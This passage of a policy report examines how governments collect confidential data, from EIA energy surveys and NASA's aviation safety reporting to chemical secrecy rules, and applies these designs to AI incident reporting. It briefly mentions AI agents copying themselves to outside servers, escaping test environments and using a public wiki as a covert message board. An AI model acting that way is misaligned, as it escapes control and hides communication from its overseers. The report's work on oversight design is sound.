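Confidentiality still mattered to the miners, even if it didn't decide the case. The trade publication Utility Dive reported on a later meeting at which EIA asked the industry for advice. One industry representative described a worry that EIA's data might be "weaponized". Margot Paez, a researcher at Georgia Tech and a fellow of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, argued that EIA was the wrong body to do the work and that miners would cooperate only with a third party, such as her university. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council thought miners would share information with either EIA or a third party, and asked why EIA had singled them out instead of surveying all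 data centres.

A university would be further from law enforcement, but it couldn't compel anyone to answer. Without special legislation, it also couldn't offer protection close to that of Title 13, because an ordinary court order could force it to hand over its files.

### The request to chip makers

The Commerce Department did better in 2021 with a request that did not follow several of the usual rules. During a worldwide computer chip shortage, its Bureau of Industry and Security asked chip makers and their customers about inventories, orders, production problems and the largest buyers of each product. The request was voluntary. It came out in late September, and answers were due on 8 November.

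Participation was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had other tools to make companies hand over data and would use them if too few cooperated. The obvious one was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to answer surveys about industries important to national defence. The Commerce Department later relied on this law when it proposed regular reports on AI training compute.

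To keep an answer confidential, a company had to mark each sensitive page "business confidential", begin the file name with "BC", and supply a public version. This made companies decide exactly which parts were secret, although nothing stopped them from marking too much.

The department received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. Its main finding, published in January 2022, was that the median chip inventory among buyers such as carmakers had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021, so closing one foreign factory for a few weeks could stop American production lines. The exercise took about four months.

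A median suited this purpose because a single company with an enormous stockpile would barely move it, though it could have dominated an average. Even if readers guessed that the median was close to some company's real figure, they couldn't tell whose.

This success suggests that companies will sometimes answer a body that isn't purely statistical. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, so it is one of the agencies that chip makers have most reason to fear. But the companies had two advantages that the Bitcoin miners lacked. The shortage was hurting them too, so they wanted the government to understand it. They could also leave things out. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, said it had answered without disclosing any information about specific customers. The department got useful information about inventories but much poorer information about who was buying what.

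A similar request to AI developers might work for information they don't mind the government having, such as shortages of power or delays in obtaining chips. It would be a bad way to learn about a serious safety failure, because the threat of compulsion is weaker when each company decides what counts as a complete answer.

### EIA tries again with data centres

EIA's new survey of data centres avoids most of the mistakes it made with the miners. The agency has reason to want compulsory answers. Its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) covered 50 data centre buildings and concluded that EIA could not publish valid estimates without a better list of sites and the industry's cooperation. By 2024 EIA was calling the voluntary approach ineffective.

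In March 2026 EIA nevertheless began with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C., where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA 2026). It asked each company about electricity use, energy sources, servers and cooling at one or more of its sites. This time it wanted to find out which questions companies could answer well. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory nationwide survey and said EIA planned a second group covering at least three more states.

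EIA published its proposal for the national survey on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every American data centre with at least one megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, and EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. EIA would collect the data under CIPSEA and publish only aggregates. It estimates that responding would take 12,200 hours in total, or nearly nine hours per response, about 17 times what it told the miners to expect for each report. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

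The notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer, although Abbey's letter said EIA planned to require it. EIA appears to have that power. Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had pointed out in March that a 1974 law lets the agency demand consumption data from facilities that use a lot of energy.

The survey may disappoint the senators who pressed for it. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes the information as necessary to hold companies accountable, including for their promises to pay a fair share of electricity costs. A national total can't show whether a particular company kept its promise. If EIA named the company, it would break the confidentiality pledge that makes the survey acceptable to the industry.

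The survey will also reveal less about AI than its subject suggests, because it covers buildings, and a developer may rent computers in dozens of buildings that belong to others. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants operators to report training separately from everyday use of AI models (*Information is Power*, 2026). That breakdown would be much more useful to an AI regulator than total electricity use, but EIA hasn't published its questions, and cloud companies might not know what their customers' chips are doing.

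Congress has meanwhile turned to electricity suppliers for some of the same facts. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026) reported that a bill passed on 1 December requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of electricity suppliers. Asking a company's supplier avoids relying on the company's honesty. The supplier's figures could also be used to check the company's own, though suppliers know only how much power a site uses.

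### Why companies answered

These collections differed in whether companies had to reply and in what the government could do with the replies.

| Collection | Compulsory? | Limited to statistics? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business surveys | Yes | Yes | Routine |
| Line of Business survey | Yes | Yes, but run by an enforcement agency | Years of litigation, which the FTC won |
| 2021 chip request | No, but the department threatened compulsion | No | More than 150 responses, some incomplete |
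| 2024 survey of miners | Yes | No | Withdrawn within weeks |
| Proposed data centre survey | EIA plans to make it so | Yes | Consultation open |

The case for separating statistics from enforcement is fairly strong. Companies fought hardest when the collector could use the answers against them or worked alongside people who could. *St. Regis* shows that the separation has to cover every copy of the answers, including the company's own. But separation doesn't prevent every dispute. The court stopped the miners' survey over cost and procedure, and a CIPSEA pledge wouldn't have reduced the work of answering it from 40 hours to 30 minutes.

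Compulsion matters because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to ignore a voluntary survey. It also protects companies that are willing to report, because they have less to fear from disclosing their incidents if their rivals must do the same. The evidence for compulsion is thinner and comes largely from EIA's poor results with voluntary data centre surveys. The chip request suggests that a credible threat of compulsion can sometimes have the same effect.

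Penalties for officials are the hardest part to assess, because the census has had strict penalties and compulsory answers together for so long that nobody can tell how much each contributes. But the Texas judge's reaction to the administrator's promise suggests that companies and courts want more than good intentions, and the threat of prison for leaking is a much firmer assurance. For AI, the law would probably also need to cover officials who take jobs at a rival developer, because they could use what they had learned without showing anyone a document.

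### When the agency finds something dangerous

The confidentiality rule that makes companies willing to answer also stops the agency from acting on their answers. Suppose a statistical agency collects incident reports from five developers under CIPSEA. Four report minor faults, and the fifth reports that an AI agent copied itself to an outside server and that the company hasn't found all the copies. Without that developer's consent, the agency's staff can't warn a regulator or the other developers. They can only include the report in next year's total, and they might not be able to publish the number of such incidents separately, because readers could work out which developer reported them.

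Officials can reasonably keep a company's low profits secret, but they should not stay silent about an escaped AI agent. An emergency exception to their confidentiality pledge would help, but any exception gives developers a reason to understate their worst incidents, and officials would have to decide how dangerous an incident must be before they could disclose it.

It would probably be better to keep the statistical survey sealed and require developers to report serious dangers separately to a body that can act on them. The 1962 amendment works in much the same way, protecting the census form while leaving regulators free to demand the underlying records. Developers could not then meet their duty to warn by telling only the statistical agency. The regulator would still need to know enough to ask the right questions, and the statistics could help by showing that a type of failure was becoming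 more common across the industry.

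## Confidential accident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

NASA runs a reporting system for aviation, through which it can warn people about a danger without revealing who reported it. The nuclear industry and hospitals have similar systems, in which a trusted intermediary collects reports of mistakes and near misses and passes on the lessons.

### A pilot's report to NASA

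In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly avoided crashing. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so a year later the FAA transferred the scheme to NASA, where it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

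Suppose a pilot turns onto the wrong taxiway because the painted markings are hard to see in the rain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of the event, with a strip at the top for a name and address.
2. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They combine it with any other reports of the same event.
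3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, in this case the airport.
4. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify something.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of reporting, removes all identifying details and destroys the original.
6. If the analysts chose the report for full analysis, the edited account goes into a public database. Some accounts also appear in a monthly newsletter.

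Only the staff of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) see the original reports. They remove the names of companies as well as people, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Pilots report partly because the FAA offers them limited immunity. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within 10 days won't face a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

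ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. In its 2025 request to renew the programme, NASA expected about 126,000 a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own schemes. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report, which doesn't pay for much analysis. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that NASA fully processed only 20% of reports.

The best evidence that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) improves safety is the many fixes that have followed its alerts. After a 2023 alert, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, but it doesn't verify the reports and can't order anyone to fix anything. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning equipment have improved too, so nobody can say how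 much ASRS contributed.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk. Records from October 2021 to December 2024 contained 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other.

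### Pooling flight data through MITRE

ASRS relies on people noticing a problem and reporting it. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA started in 2007, also uses data that aircraft record automatically.

Suppose an airline's planes often descend too steeply into a mountainous airport. The airline records each descent and gives the data, with identities removed, to MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the government. MITRE combines the data with other airlines' records and more than two dozen other datasets. If every airline has the problem, the approach route is probably at fault and the FAA can redesign it. If only one does, that airline can see from the industry benchmark that it needs to retrain its pilots.

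The benchmarks are a large part of the incentive to join. In an early account, the Flight Safety Foundation counted 40 American airlines that had signed agreements with MITRE. MITRE later recruited over 165 partners from business and private aviation.

Airlines also joined because MITRE safeguards their data, which keeps it away from the FAA's enforcement staff. But in 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found, in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, that the FAA's safety inspectors also had only limited access to the confidential data. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most inspectors didn't use the system and that the FAA was still years away from using it to predict problems. A follow-up review found that the FAA had made progress but that prediction was still weak. Competitors clearly do pool sensitive data through ASIAS, but there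 is much less evidence about how many accidents this has prevented.

### Peer review of nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It had 27 members in 2007, so it is closer in size to the AI industry than the aviation schemes are.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff borrowed from other plants. If the team sees operators skipping a checklist step, for example, it tells the managers and describes the problem in a confidential report. It also gives the plant an overall rating. INPO shares any lesson that applies elsewhere with its other members but not with the public.

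A bad rating is embarrassing because chief executives hear each other's ratings at a private meeting. It can also raise insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can use the evaluations too, and Congress's audit office examined how it did so (GAO 1991).

In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. Such shutdowns are now rare. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Peer pressure sometimes failed without the regulator's help. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but it was the NRC that shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and that, with no competitors, it has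 become obsessed with paperwork.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

Hospitals fear lawsuits more than they fear regulators, so a 2005 law created patient safety organisations, which collect reports that courts generally can't force hospitals to hand over.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose because a pump is confusing to program. The hospital writes a report for its patient safety organisation, whose staff compare it with reports from other hospitals and suggest changes, such as a lower maximum setting. They may also send a version with identities removed to a national database. The patient's lawyer can't obtain the report but can still obtain the medical records, much as American regulators can demand the sales records behind a company's census form.

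In 2019 the health department's inspector general found, in *Patient Safety Organizations*, that over half of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But 31 of the 74 organisations couldn't contribute to the national database because they didn't use its standard format.

By 2025 the inspector general had concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* that the scheme had fallen short nationally. Some hospitals still withheld data because they weren't sure the legal protection would hold. Reviews of medical records found that about 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008, just before the scheme began, and 25% in October 2018. The scheme may have helped individual hospitals, but these figures suggest that its national effect was small.

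### Why report counts are not accident rates

The medical reviews are informative because, unlike counts of voluntary reports, they didn't depend on anyone choosing to report. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, mostly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. When reports rose by 11% in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture". Air traffic controllers had earlier begun reporting far more after they got their own protected scheme, according to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012).

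Suppose pilots make 1,000 runway errors in one year and report 10% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 20%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 160, even though the number of errors falls by a fifth.

Measuring how often incidents occur requires a random sample and a measure of exposure, such as hours flown. NASA tried this in a survey that asked randomly chosen pilots what they had seen and how much they had flown. GAO judged the survey a successful proof of concept that needed revision. In 2007 NASA at first refused to release the results, partly because they might harm the airlines' business. AI developers could do this more easily by checking a random sample of their agents' logs to estimate incidents per million tasks.

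### Compulsory reports on automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), by contrast, publishes crash reports on automated cars under each company's name. Since 2021, a standing order has required the companies it names to report certain crashes that happen while automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covers robotaxis and driver-assistance systems that need an attentive driver. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

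NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) allows companies to claim confidentiality for only three fields in a crash report: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The agency refuses to protect anything else because the public can usually get the other facts from police and crash databases.

According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla filed about 85% of the driver-assistance reports and withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. The Washington Post sued for the missing details, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Tesla's narratives and software versions could stay secret. Because the judge considered how Tesla itself normally treats such information, not how the industry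 does (FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026)), a company can strengthen its claim to secrecy by consistently keeping such information private.

Tesla also withheld all 17 narratives about its robotaxi crashes until May 2026. When it released them, Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, concluded that most of the crashes weren't the automated system's fault. But the narratives also showed that at least two crashes happened while a person was driving the car remotely, a risk that the redactions had hidden.

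Crashes could still be identified when the narratives were withheld. By October 2026 Electrek had used the place, month, vehicle and time to match nine of Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news. The next month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches.

The order's amendments mostly changed what companies must report. The August 2021 amendment only introduced a new online form. The third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, gave companies five days to report severe crashes and let them report lesser ones monthly. It excluded many robotaxi crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, and driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because the car needed towing. It also ended most duplicate reports. Any fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules.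 The three confidential fields stayed the same, despite objections from groups such as Consumer Reports.

Even complete reports wouldn't show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how far their cars have travelled. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data also learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Similarly, an AI developer with excellent monitoring could look reckless because it finds more incidents to report. Requiring companies to report doesn't ensure that they do so promptly, either. By September 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

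### Applying these designs to AI

Two of the best-known public databases of AI incidents held 905 and 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone can contribute, but neither database offers an incentive to do so, and outsiders can't report incidents they don't know about.

Several proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting, and California has since required developers to report serious incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reports would ease companies' concerns about their reputations. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent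 investigators, because otherwise companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicise them.

Immunity may be harder to copy than confidentiality. It works in aviation because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence and promises not to do so in return for a report. An AI regulator that rarely punishes anyone has little to offer developers in exchange. The regulator also couldn't protect a developer from customers' lawsuits without a law like the one for hospitals.

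Hiding the source is harder still. Dozens of airlines use the same airports and fly the same types of aircraft, so a report about a confusing taxiway could come from any of them. There are only a few frontier developers, and each has its own models and tools. Suppose one of them reported an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. An intermediary might edit the report like this:

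| Original detail | Edited version | What other developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | First half of the year | Whether the incident came before a known software fix |
| An unreleased coding model | An AI agent | Which kinds of model to check first |
| A server for downloading software packages | An approved network connection | Which connection to close |
| Messages on a German-language wiki | Messages on a public website | Where to look for similar traces |

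Anyone who had read about the wiki would probably still recognise the incident, and the edited version is much less useful to a security team. For a serious flaw, it would be better to keep the technical detail about the connection and send it only to developers that might share the flaw. They might guess who reported the flaw, but they could fix it.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes replacing narratives with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. If the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sorted its 2023 reports into five types and four levels of severity, each of the 20 combinations would contain about 5,300 reports on average. The average would be only two if frontier developers reported 40 incidents a year. Categories would also leave out the sequence of events, which another developer usually needs to prevent a repeat.

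The same proposal cites an EU aviation regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reports, requires officials to remove identifying details and generally protects people who report honest mistakes. Dividing compulsory from voluntary reports would also suit AI. Developers would have to report serious incidents to a regulator that knows their names, and could voluntarily report near misses to a neutral body. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes coverage of near misses among its criteria for judging incident reporting.

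A system like ASRS would probably work best for the many businesses that use AI agents. They depend on a few shared models, much as airlines fly the same aircraft. A report that an agent had deleted a customer's files could come from thousands of businesses, so the one reporting it could describe the failure in detail without revealing its identity, although the model's developer might still want its own name removed. Employees of frontier developers could use the system too, but NASA's method would protect them less if, for example, only six people had worked on the test that went wrong.

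INPO is a more realistic model for the developers themselves because it doesn't depend on anonymity. Its members know whose plant they are inspecting. But most of the utilities that founded INPO had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked, whereas AI developers would be letting in their closest competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could hire permanent inspectors instead of borrowing them from rivals, though it would still need a regulator willing to act when a member ignored the inspectors' advice.

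## Describing a secret in general terms

An intermediary writes a generic description when it changes "an unreleased coding model" to "an AI agent" in an incident report. American chemical companies have done something similar for decades, because workers and the public want to know what is in products whose formulas manufacturers want to keep secret.

### Generic names for secret chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, lets a company keep a chemical's exact name confidential if it supplies a generic name for the public. The Environmental Protection Agency, which administers the law, requires the generic name to describe the chemical's structure "as specifically as practicable" while protecting the confidential features (*Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2023).

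A chemical's full name lists its parts, so a company can hide one part by substituting a vaguer word. EPA's *Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identities* (2015), an online copy of guidelines from 1985, gives the example of a chemical whose full name contains "undecafluoro" and ends in "hexanamide". "Undecafluoro" means eleven fluorine atoms, and "hexan" means a chain of six carbon atoms. The acceptable generic names include these three, abridged here:

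| Hidden detail | Generic name |
|---|---|
| Number of fluorine atoms | Polyfluoro … hexanamide |
| Length of the carbon chain | Undecafluoro … alkanamide |
| The fluorine itself | … undecasubstituted hexanamide |

The second name protects very little. A chemist who guesses that the chain is straight and holds as much fluorine as it can will work out from the eleven fluorine atoms that it has six carbons.

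The third name hides the fact that the chemical is a PFAS, which is what the public most needs to know. PFAS are a large class of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment and have been a growing health concern. Someone trying to avoid them would recognise the chemical from either of the first two names but not from the third.

*The Case of the Missing PFAS* (Ellis and Liskow, 2022) describes how generic names that concealed fluorine kept some PFAS off EPA's public list. EPA's website said the agency had approved over 600 PFAS through an exemption for chemicals made in small quantities, but the list contained only 488. EPA refused to identify the others. Their generic names didn't contain "fluor", so listing them as PFAS would have revealed that they contained fluorine. EPA's 2018 guidance lets companies replace "fluor" with "halo", which also covers chlorine and bromine.

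Ellis and Liskow of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argue that saying a chemical belongs to a large class is far from disclosing its structure. Hundreds of PFAS have more descriptive names, which supports their argument. The naming guidelines limited how many details a company could hide without a written justification, but not which ones. An AI regulator could avoid this mistake by first deciding which facts every description must include, such as whether an AI agent got out of its test environment.

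A company planning to make a chemical may need to know whether EPA's confidential list already includes it, which a generic name doesn't reveal. EPA can tell the company if it shows that it genuinely intends to make or import the chemical. Similarly, a developer that had found a flaw in its own agents could ask a regulator whether anyone else had reported the same flaw, without learning who.

### How often companies claimed too much

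Companies choose vague names when left to themselves. In most cases under the 1985 guidelines, EPA found the proposed name too generic and negotiated a more specific one.

Since 2016 the law has also required EPA to review secrecy claims. EPA must rule within 90 days on every claim for the identity of a chemical already on the market, and on at least a quarter of most other claims. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, it had decided 10,693 cases by April 2025. It approved every claim it reviewed in 61% of those cases, denied every claim in 28%, and gave a mixed decision in 11%.

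Companies therefore lost at least part of what they asked for in 39% of decided cases. The figures cover all kinds of confidential information, not just chemical names, and don't distinguish unjustified secrecy from bad paperwork. Even so, they are a good reason not to take companies' claims on trust.

Denison, in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, complained that EPA published its first results three and a half years after Congress changed the law. EPA had approved 97.8% of the first 667 claims in whole or in part, and EDF found that it gave the same boilerplate explanation for 608 of them. Nobody outside EPA could tell whether the approval rate was high because companies had been careful or because reviewers had been lenient.

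Reviews also take a lot of work. EPA's totals imply that about 7,500 of 25,027 cases were still waiting for a decision in April 2025, although EPA separately gives a much higher figure. EPA has declined to check every generic name when a company submits it, calling this impractical. An AI regulator would have an easier job, with 200 claims a year to review if five developers each made 40.

### Ranges on safety data sheets

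A safety data sheet tells workers and emergency crews which hazardous chemicals a product contains. The manufacturer can keep the exact percentage of an ingredient secret and give a range instead.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had rules for giving a chemical's percentage as a range even before it tightened them in 2024. OSHA (2017) told manufacturers not to leave the percentage blank, to use the narrowest range possible, and never to include zero. A range of 0–5% would leave a firefighter unsure whether the chemical was present. Similarly, an AI developer that reported "between 0 and 5 serious incidents" would leave readers unsure whether any had occurred.

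Under the 2024 rule, a manufacturer that keeps the percentage secret must choose its range from a fixed list of narrow ranges that Health Canada already used, according to Chemical Processing's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*. Haynes Boone's *OSHA Plans to Amend the Hazard Communication Standard* adds that the manufacturer must still choose the narrowest range that applies.

A set list of ranges prevents manufacturers from choosing a range that is too wide to be useful or one that reveals the exact figure. Suppose a product is 12% solvent. A manufacturer that writes its own range could choose 1–60%, and workers would learn almost nothing. Or it might habitually add and subtract two points and publish 10–14%, in which case a rival that noticed the habit could take the midpoint. If the list offered 5–10% and 10–30%, manufacturers with 12%, 20% or 28% solvent would all publish 10–30%.

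But a fixed list can still be too coarse. The eCFR's *What information to report* sets out five bands for the concentration of PFAS in a product on EPA's reporting form: under 1%, 1–30%, 30–60%, 60–90%, and 90% or more. A product with 2% and one with 29% fall in the same band. The form's rule for reporting each use's share of production handles small numbers better, because companies round to the nearest 10% but must not round a share below 5% down to zero.

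### Listing fracking ingredients apart from products

Oil and gas companies break open underground rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals. Many states require them to report the chemicals to FracFocus, an online registry. Suppliers often sell the chemicals as ready-made mixtures and want to protect the recipes.

On the traditional FracFocus form for reporting fracking chemicals, a company lists each product with its ingredients. A newer form has one list of products and a separate list of all the ingredients. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) gives the example of HAI-404M, a product that prevents corrosion. On the new form, its ingredients, which include methanol and isopropanol, appear in a single list with those of every other product used in the well. Neighbours can see everything that went underground,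 but a competitor can't easily tell what is in HAI-404M.

The new form looks better than a range, because it hides only the links between products and ingredients. FracFocus made it the default in 2016, expecting companies to withhold less. Trickey and colleagues counted the forms that withheld at least one ingredient:

| Period | Traditional form | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 change | 91% | 56% |
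| July–September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October–December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

Before the change, only 1,036 of 73,899 forms used separate lists, probably because the companies that opted in already wanted to disclose more. Once the format became common, its advantage disappeared within about two years. In *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023) found that the share of all forms with a trade secret claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. Some companies described a secret ingredient only as a "surfactant blend" or a "polymer".

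These percentages overstate the secrecy, because a form counts as withholding information even if it leaves out only one ingredient. Companies withheld about 18% of the individual entries that Trickey and colleagues examined, though any one of the withheld ingredients could be the one that contaminates a well.

California was the main exception. All 370 of its forms used separate lists and none withheld anything, according to Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Supplementary appendix*. In Alaska, 98% of the 45 forms used separate lists, yet 47% withheld an ingredient. The law probably explains the difference, since Underhill and colleagues report that every state except California lets companies designate a chemical's identity as proprietary, usually with little or no oversight. Separate lists may have made California's rule easier for companies to accept. In other states, they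 made disclosure less harmful to companies, which could still withhold ingredients without penalty.

### Summaries of AI training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It has no exemption for trade secrets, so a developer's only protection is how general the summary can be. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, lists what it must cover:

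- the sources or owners of the datasets
- why and how the developer collected, processed and modified them
- the kinds of data and the scale of the datasets
- whether they include personal information or other people's intellectual property
- the dates when the developer used them

Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries, while xAI has challenged the law in court. Hattingh doubts that a summary as general as Anthropic's or OpenAI's would reveal a trade secret. A developer with a new way to filter data could say that it filters data without describing the method. It also doesn't have to say how it divides its datasets between early and late stages of training, much as a fracking company can list its ingredients without linking them to products.

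The drawback is that almost any developer could say it filters its data. A biologist couldn't learn from that answer whether the filter removed papers on making viruses more contagious.

How much a general answer conveys depends on the question. Hattingh suggests that dates can show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and a short answer is enough for that. Another suggested use of information about training data is to judge whether the model saw test questions. The answer "public websites" would not help with this, because those websites might or might not have included the questions. A regulator would learn more by naming 20 common tests and asking which of them the developer had found in its data. The developer's answer would reveal very little about how it chose the rest of the data.

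### One question at four levels of detail

Suppose a developer has announced a training run of 100 days on 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example, and a regulator wants to know how much compute it used. The true figure is 3.5 × 10^26 operations, up from 0.9 × 10^26 for the previous year's run. At full speed, the chips would have performed 8.6 × 10^26 operations.

A rival could use the answer to work out what share of the chips' full speed the developer achieved. That information is valuable because a developer that achieves a higher share gets more training from the same hardware.

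| Question | Answer | What the regulator can decide | What the rival can infer about the share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure? | 3.5 × 10^26 | Whether any threshold applies, including one set later, and whether the figure fits the developer's other reports | About 40% |
| Order of magnitude? | Between 10^26 and 10^27 | Which broad size class the run belongs to, and so which developers to examine first | At least 12% |
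| Above 10^26? | Yes | Whether that one threshold applies | At least 12% |
| Change since last year? | 3.9 times as much | Whether the developer is expanding unusually fast | 36–45%, if the rival puts last year's run at 0.8–1.0 × 10^26 |

This rival can learn nearly as much from the growth figure as from the exact figure, although the growth figure seems the least revealing because it contains no amount of compute. The regulator, however, can't tell from it whether the run crossed the threshold.

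The order of magnitude is the best of the four to publish. It reveals no more to this rival than the threshold answer does, because the rival already knows the chips couldn't have reached 10^27. It is more useful to the regulator across the industry, because it distinguishes a run of 5 × 10^25 from one of 5 × 10^23, which would both get a "no" to the threshold question. The developer could still file the exact figure confidentially.

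A yes-or-no answer can also be revealing if the true figure is near the threshold. If a rival had estimated from power use that a run took between 0.6 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a "yes" would narrow that to between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^26.

### When a range gives away the idea

A range protects a secret only if the secret's value lies in the precise number. Suppose developers had to report, in broad bands, what share of their training compute they spent on a particular technique. If a rival that spends 5% learns that the leading developer spends 30–60%, it knows the technique is probably worth much more compute. It can then find the best percentage through its own experiments.

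A general description wouldn't protect Hattingh's hypothetical safety test either, because rivals could copy the test from its basic premise. Hattingh adds that outsiders may sometimes need the actual databases or model weights to understand a risk. In such cases, a developer should show the details to a trusted intermediary, which can then publish its own judgement of the test.

### Making a general answer checkable

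If a developer describes a model's biological risk as "moderate" and also decides what "moderate" means, nobody can show that the description is wrong. A regulator can prevent this by defining the risk levels before anyone answers and using the same definitions for every developer. Each level should correspond to something a tester could observe, such as whether the model helped novices complete a particular laboratory task.

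Somebody other than the developer also needs access to the full version. EPA can tell that a generic name is too vague because it knows the real one. METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from its report, so it could tell readers that important evidence was missing.

Finally, there has to be a way to contest a description. Hattingh proposes that AI developers send the state attorney general their redactions and the reasons for them. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to disclose the information, and would then publish a revised document.

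When a company and a regulator can't agree on a general description, it matters who decides. Under a rule that EPA used until August 2023, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Chemical identity* (2023), EPA could propose a more specific chemical name than the company's. The company had 30 days to explain why that name would reveal a secret and to offer another. If EPA still wasn't satisfied, it could publish the name it preferred, so a company gained little by stalling.

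EPA also makes companies justify their secrecy from the start. For PFAS reports, eCFR's *Confidentiality claims* requires a company to explain why disclosure would probably cause it substantial harm. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret must also say whether competitors could discover it by analysing the product. A company official must certify the claims, and deliberate falsehoods carry criminal penalties. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer whether a rival could learn the information it wants to keep secret by using the model.

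Most of these claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them, and EPA expected the first claims under the 2016 law to expire in June 2026. Ten years would be far too long for AI. A developer's compute figure from 2016 would have little commercial value now, so an AI regulator could reasonably require developers to renew their claims every year or two.

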